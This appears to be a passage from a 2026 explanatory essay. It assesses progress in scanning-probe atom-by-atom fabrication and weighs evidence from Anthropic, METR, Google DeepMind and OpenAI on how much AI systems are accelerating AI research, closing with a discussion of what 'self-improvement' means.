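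These results show that the sticky-fingers objection does not hold as a general rule, since a tool can carry a fragment and release it in the chosen place. They also answer the fat-fingers objection, because one tool with one point of contact was enough, and the bonds in the carbon pair and the silicon crystal controlled the other atoms. In these cases, pushing usually produced the right reaction, contrary to Smalley's prediction.

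But Smalley's remark that chemistry is subtle holds up fairly well. When the tool pulls back, either the carbon–germanium bond or the new carbon–silicon bond could break. The team calculated their strengths at 5.200 and 5.139 electronvolts respectively. That difference is too small to predict which bond would break first and, if anything, suggests it would be the carbon–silicon bond. In practice the carbon–germanium bond nearly always broke, so the design worked, but the designers could not have been sure of that from the calculation.

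### Choosing which bond breaks

Preparing the site mattered as much as the tool. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, used the same tool on bare silicon, with no hydrogen coating and no prepared gap. The tool left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 tries (54%). In many of the others, it pulled a silicon atom out of the surface.

The team then redesigned the tool to do only the second job. They replaced the germanium atom in the cage with carbon, which holds the head more tightly, and shortened the legs so that the molecule could stand in fewer ways. The new tool removed silicon in 63 of 63 tries at 4 K and in 100 of 100 at 77 K, and never left carbon behind. A run of 100 successes is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%, but the improvement is clear. It is also the kind of improvement Drexler had described to Smalley, in which chemists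 respond to a wrong product by changing the conditions.

With this tool the team removed about ten silicon atoms one by one to make an L-shaped pit. In some attempts a second silicon atom came loose and stayed on the surface, and the operator could pick it up with another tool. This is a simple form of the error correction that Smalley had asked about, although a person has to notice the error.

The same experiments show why Jones worried about surfaces. A single missing silicon atom made its neighbours switch back and forth between positions, even at 4 K. When the team removed two atoms from adjacent rows, the atoms left behind paired up by themselves in a new position between the rows. The designer of a larger structure would have to predict such shifts at every intermediate stage, and some half-built structures may not stay stable long enough to be finished. This is a problem for particular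 designs, and it is too early to say how many.

Smalley's list of reliable reactions is still very short, but it now has at least four entries: removing hydrogen, removing silicon, placing a pair of carbon atoms on silicon, and adding one pair to another. Biostasis argues that fat and sticky fingers have turned out to be design problems rather than "fundamental prohibitions". This is right for these four reactions, but making diamond gears would take many more, including reactions that build upwards in three dimensions, and each would need its own tool and tests.

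### The distance to a molecular factory

The experiments avoid the conditions Jones wrote about by taking place in an ultra-high vacuum, where there is no water, and at temperatures where thermal motion is slight. At room temperature, the same tool would wander almost nine times as far as at 4 K, and loose atoms would move about on the surface more easily. Silicon was removed at 77 K, which is closer to room temperature but still −196°C, and the carbon placements were all at 4 K. A factory could in principle stay cold and still make products that work in a warm room, as chip factories use vacuum chambers to make chips that work in air. To stay cold, it would have to remove the heat from its own reactions, which gets harder as it runs faster.

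Mass production is much further off. A cube of diamond a thousandth of a millimetre on each side contains about 176 billion atoms. A single tool that placed two atoms at a time, once a second, would need 2,800 years to build it, even without stopping to check its work. At Drexler's million operations per second, it would take about a day. The present method is far slower than either, because the operator takes an image after every approach and must find a new molecule for every reaction. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that Oak Ridge National Laboratory has developed an AI system that can manipulate individual molecules, so software may take over some of this work. Making a useful amount would still require enormous numbers of tools working at once.

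They would also have to make fewer mistakes. If each step succeeds 93% of the time, only about one structure in 1,400 gets through 100 steps without an error. Unless the machine could find and repair its mistakes along the way, a part that takes a million steps would need an error rate below one in a million to have an even chance of being perfect.

A machine that copies itself is the most distant goal. Each tool in these experiments works only once, and no one has shown how to reload it in place. The tools are made by ordinary chemistry in flasks. The team then evaporates them onto the silicon, where they land at random and only some stand upright. To copy itself, the apparatus would have to make the tools' cages and legs, the silicon probe, the crystals that move it, the vacuum chamber and the electronics. So far it can make only flat patterns of at most a few dozen atoms, with no moving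 parts.

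## How far have AI systems improved AI systems?

No molecular machine can yet help make a better one, but language models already write most of the code at some of the companies that build them. In 2026, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published figures relevant to how much this helps. The figures range from no significant acceleration to an eightfold increase, partly because they measure different things.

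### Code, surveys and small tests at Anthropic

Anthropic's June 2026 report draws on internal records that the company had not published before. The table shows how five measures changed.

| Measure | Earlier result | Latest result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code written by Claude | Low single digits, before February 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 |
| Code merged per engineer per day | The 2024 level | Eight times as much, second quarter of 2026 |
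| Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks | About 26%, late 2025 | 76%, May 2026 |
| Speed-up of a small training program | About 3-fold, May 2025 | About 52-fold, April 2026 |
| How often Claude's next step beat a researcher's | 51%, November 2025 | 64%, April 2026 |

Merged code is code that the company has accepted into its shared codebase. Anthropic thinks the eightfold rise in lines of merged code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the extra code does work that people would otherwise have left undone. For example, in April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this, so without Claude the company would probably have left the errors unfixed.

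Even so, a very small gain seems unlikely given that much extra code. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests AI models, argues that Anthropic's researchers have more than doubled their output, if a line of code is worth as much as before. To illustrate with a simple model, suppose a researcher's output depends on code and on their other work, with code counting for a third. Eight times as much code then doubles the output, because 8<sup>1/3</sup> is 2. If half of the code is padding, output rises by a factor of only about 1.6. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

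Anthropic also asked 130 research staff in March 2026 how much more they produced with its Mythos Preview model than they would without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this means the company would do equally well without AI if every employee did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. The post's author considers that very unlikely, and Anthropic itself expects the true gain was somewhat lower. When METR (2026) reviewed one of the company's risk reports, it judged that a staff survey gave little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the sample size and because people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up.

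An experiment would be better than a survey, but experiments have become hard to run. METR (2026) tried to measure how much AI tools speed up software developers, but a growing number of developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who refused were probably the ones AI helped most, so the experiment would underestimate the speedup.

The speed-up test in the table doesn't rely on self-reports. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast. The starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement, so a 52-fold gain doesn't mean a real training run could go 52 times faster. As with AlphaEvolve, people decide the goal and how to score it in advance.

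The next-step test comes closer to measuring research judgement. Anthropic found 129 moments at which one of its researchers, working with Claude, was about to take an unproductive detour. Each model was given the work up to that point and suggested what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. Because the researcher was about to make a mistake at each of these moments, a good score was fairly easy to get. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If the two kinds of moment were equally common, Claude would win about 42% of the time overall.

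In another trial, Claude agents worked on an open research problem, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as if it had been trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

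### METR's estimate of the acceleration

More code and faster experiments matter for self-improvement only if the resulting models get better sooner. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether they do. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free.

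METR mainly used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from different tests, to compare how fast Anthropic's models improved before and after October 2025. Their combined scores rose 1.9 times as fast after that date, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

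The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the analyst treats the scores. Including models from other companies reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that other developers may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. Adding recent unreleased internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who saw only the public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace.

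METR tentatively guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the acceleration. If Anthropic's pace of progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the old one. AI would then have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

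Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning behind that share, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and did so to avoid helping its competitors. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, and added that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report show how much such omissions can matter. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators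 in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The acceleration may instead have come from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Developers train them largely by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of posts, the pseudonymous writer notes that the scores of OpenAI's models began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Coding agents were too weak at the time to explain the change. Anthropic's models did not begin improving faster then, so the doubling of their rate of improvement in late 2025 may be the same one-off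 gain a year later. Epoch AI, the research institute behind the original index, also found that three of four measures of capability accelerated around the time reasoning models appeared. The fourth, which allows a model only five attempts at a task and no external tools, did not.

A new training method should raise the pace once, whereas AI speeding up AI research should keep raising it. Anthropic's scores look to nostalgebraist like two roughly straight lines with a bend between them, which fits a one-off gain better. But it is hard to tell a straight line from a gentle curve using a year of noisy scores, and METR saw internal evidence that nostalgebraist did not. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, although the material Anthropic removed includes METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. The doubling is fairly well supported,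 but the estimate of AI's contribution to it rests largely on METR's judgement.

### Two statements from Google DeepMind

By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report for a model released in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development at Google DeepMind. It found that some parts of the work were becoming automatic while people remained involved. The news site Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate and that people still steered or contributed to about 88% of code changes. Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

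The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that AI was by then generating 75% of Google's new code, up from 25% in October 2024, with human developers reviewing it. That share tripled without a measurable acceleration in progress, which is a good reason not to infer faster progress from the share of code that AI writes.

On 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) describes recursive self-improvement as AI helping scientists to design, train, debug and improve its successors. This is much looser than Anthropic's definition, which requires an AI system to do all of this work by itself.

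The two statements are compatible. When ideas get harder to find, a laboratory needs more research effort every year to keep the same pace, as in the economists' growth model. If AI supplies the extra effort, it can be a major factor in progress even when progress doesn't accelerate. The laboratory may also have sped up between October and late November, but an executive's remark in an interview is weaker evidence than an index.

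### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

OpenAI published a more basic measure. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of a text. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next. If p is always 0.5, the loss is 0.69, and if p is always 0.9, the loss is 0.11. Perplexity is e raised to the loss. A perplexity of 2 means the model's uncertainty is the same as in a choice between two equally likely options.

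Companies usually keep these numbers secret because competitors could use them to judge a company's progress. But Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released OpenAI's numbers on 22 November. He said the industry urgently needs shared safety measures (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same unseen sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity went from falling about 2% a year to falling about 14% a year. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power and the amount of data, would have suggested a slowdown instead.

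AI systems doing AI research are one possible cause of the recent speedup, but the pseudonymous gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, proposes a more ordinary one. OpenAI is widely thought to have failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw suggests that OpenAI fixed its pretraining, applied two years of discoveries by human researchers, and then used computing power it couldn't exploit before. The long stagnation would also make the recovery look steeper. gw doesn't claim to be certain, but treats this as the default explanation. That seems reasonable, because the timing fits and the explanation doesn't require a new kind of feedback. It could prove wrong if the loss keeps falling at the new rate well after OpenAI has used up its backlog of discoveries.

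### Why the measures disagree

Lines of code measure an input to research, and gains in inputs lead to smaller gains in outputs, which are measured by test scores and loss. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI made engineers at one leading company 1.6 times as fast but made overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Engineering is only part of the work. Better algorithms also depend on computing power for experiments, and better models also come from larger training runs and more data. Human review is another limit at Anthropic, where Claude now produces code faster than people can review it.

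The two figures also measure different things, so they could differ even if both measurements were perfect. The eightfold rise is in how much code each engineer produces, while METR's doubling is in how fast the models improve.

Models with similar loss can have different test scores because loss covers only the first stage of training, called pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which takes place after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, makes the same point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but still calls loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be at the end of pretraining.

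Since February the gap has opened in the other direction. OpenAI's loss has departed sharply from its old trend, but the Epoch index and a similar one from METR have not. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), from the Swedish news site Techkoll, reports a hypothesis that METR published on 5 December. Models may differ in how well they use a long output, such as pages of reasoning before an answer. A model could then become much better at predicting the next piece of text without improving as much on tests that let it reason at length.

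Test scores have their own weaknesses. A March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* reports that open-source maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. Tests also have too few questions that are hard for strong models. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

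The ideal measure would compare how long a laboratory takes to reach a fixed research goal with and without AI. No company has published such a comparison, and it would be difficult to arrange because staff are unwilling to give up their coding agents.

### What counts as the "self"

Even if METR is right that AI caused most of the acceleration at Anthropic, it isn't obvious that anything improved itself. Claude writes code and runs experiments, and the company then trains a new model. The Claude that did the work doesn't change, unlike the coding agents that edit their own harness. The artist and writer Eryk Salvaggio objects to the word "self" here because the system depends on people and on resources it did not make.

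One reply is that organisms also depend on an environment they did not make. A bacterium needs sugar, and a wolf needs deer, forests and oxygen, but we still say that the wolf grows and heals itself. If needing outside supplies ruled out self-improvement, no living thing could improve itself either.

The reply works for supplies but not for decisions. Supplying a bacterium with sugar doesn't involve choosing which of its genes should change. A dairy breeder does choose which bulls will have daughters, and rightly gets much of the credit for the extra milk, although the cows do all the growing. It is therefore useful to ask which human contributions to an AI laboratory are supplies, like the sugar, and which are decisions, like the breeder's.

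Developing AI systems takes chips, electricity and money, but better software can get more out of each chip. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said most Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, and many took far fewer. If a chip does 400 trillion operations a second, 30,000 chips could do 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a little over three months. McCandlish's figure suggests that the size of the training runs alone does not explain the models' improvement, but it leaves out the computing power Anthropic used for experiments and for running its agents.

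People still build the chip factories and power stations, and Anthropic lists chip production and the expansion of electricity grids among the things that could stall progress. Investors supply much of the money. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported in early November that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in what could be the largest such sale ever. Investors can refuse to fund the work, but they don't choose between two versions of a training program.

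People still do part of the breeder's work of setting goals, choosing what to change and judging the result, but their share is shrinking. According to Anthropic, people still supply the goal of an engineering task but no longer need to supply the method. Claude lags well behind people in choosing goals, and staff are still better at deciding which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. In the supervision project, the agents chose everything except the problem and the scoring rules, but those two determined what would count as an improvement.

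Machines are taking over the evaluation of work most visibly in code review. A Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change to Anthropic's codebase before the company accepts it. In a test on past changes, it would have caught about a third of the bugs that later caused incidents on the company's public website. At Google, a person steered or contributed to 88% of code changes, so about 12% went through without human involvement of either kind. The figure doesn't show how important those changes were or who decided that the work was worth doing.

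These shares may change quickly. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly close to full automation by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that models will improve at choosing problems in the same way as they improve at solving them. Anthropic considers that possible, since earlier models struggled to explain jokes and later models learned to. But in Anthropic's next-step test, the models' suggestions usually lose when the researcher has chosen well.

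The answer also depends on what counts as the "self". If it is a single model, Claude has helped to make better successors but has not improved itself. If it is the whole laboratory, including its staff, models and computers, Anthropic has improved itself, and its tools now do much of the work. By that standard, however, Engelbart's laboratory was already improving itself in the 1960s.
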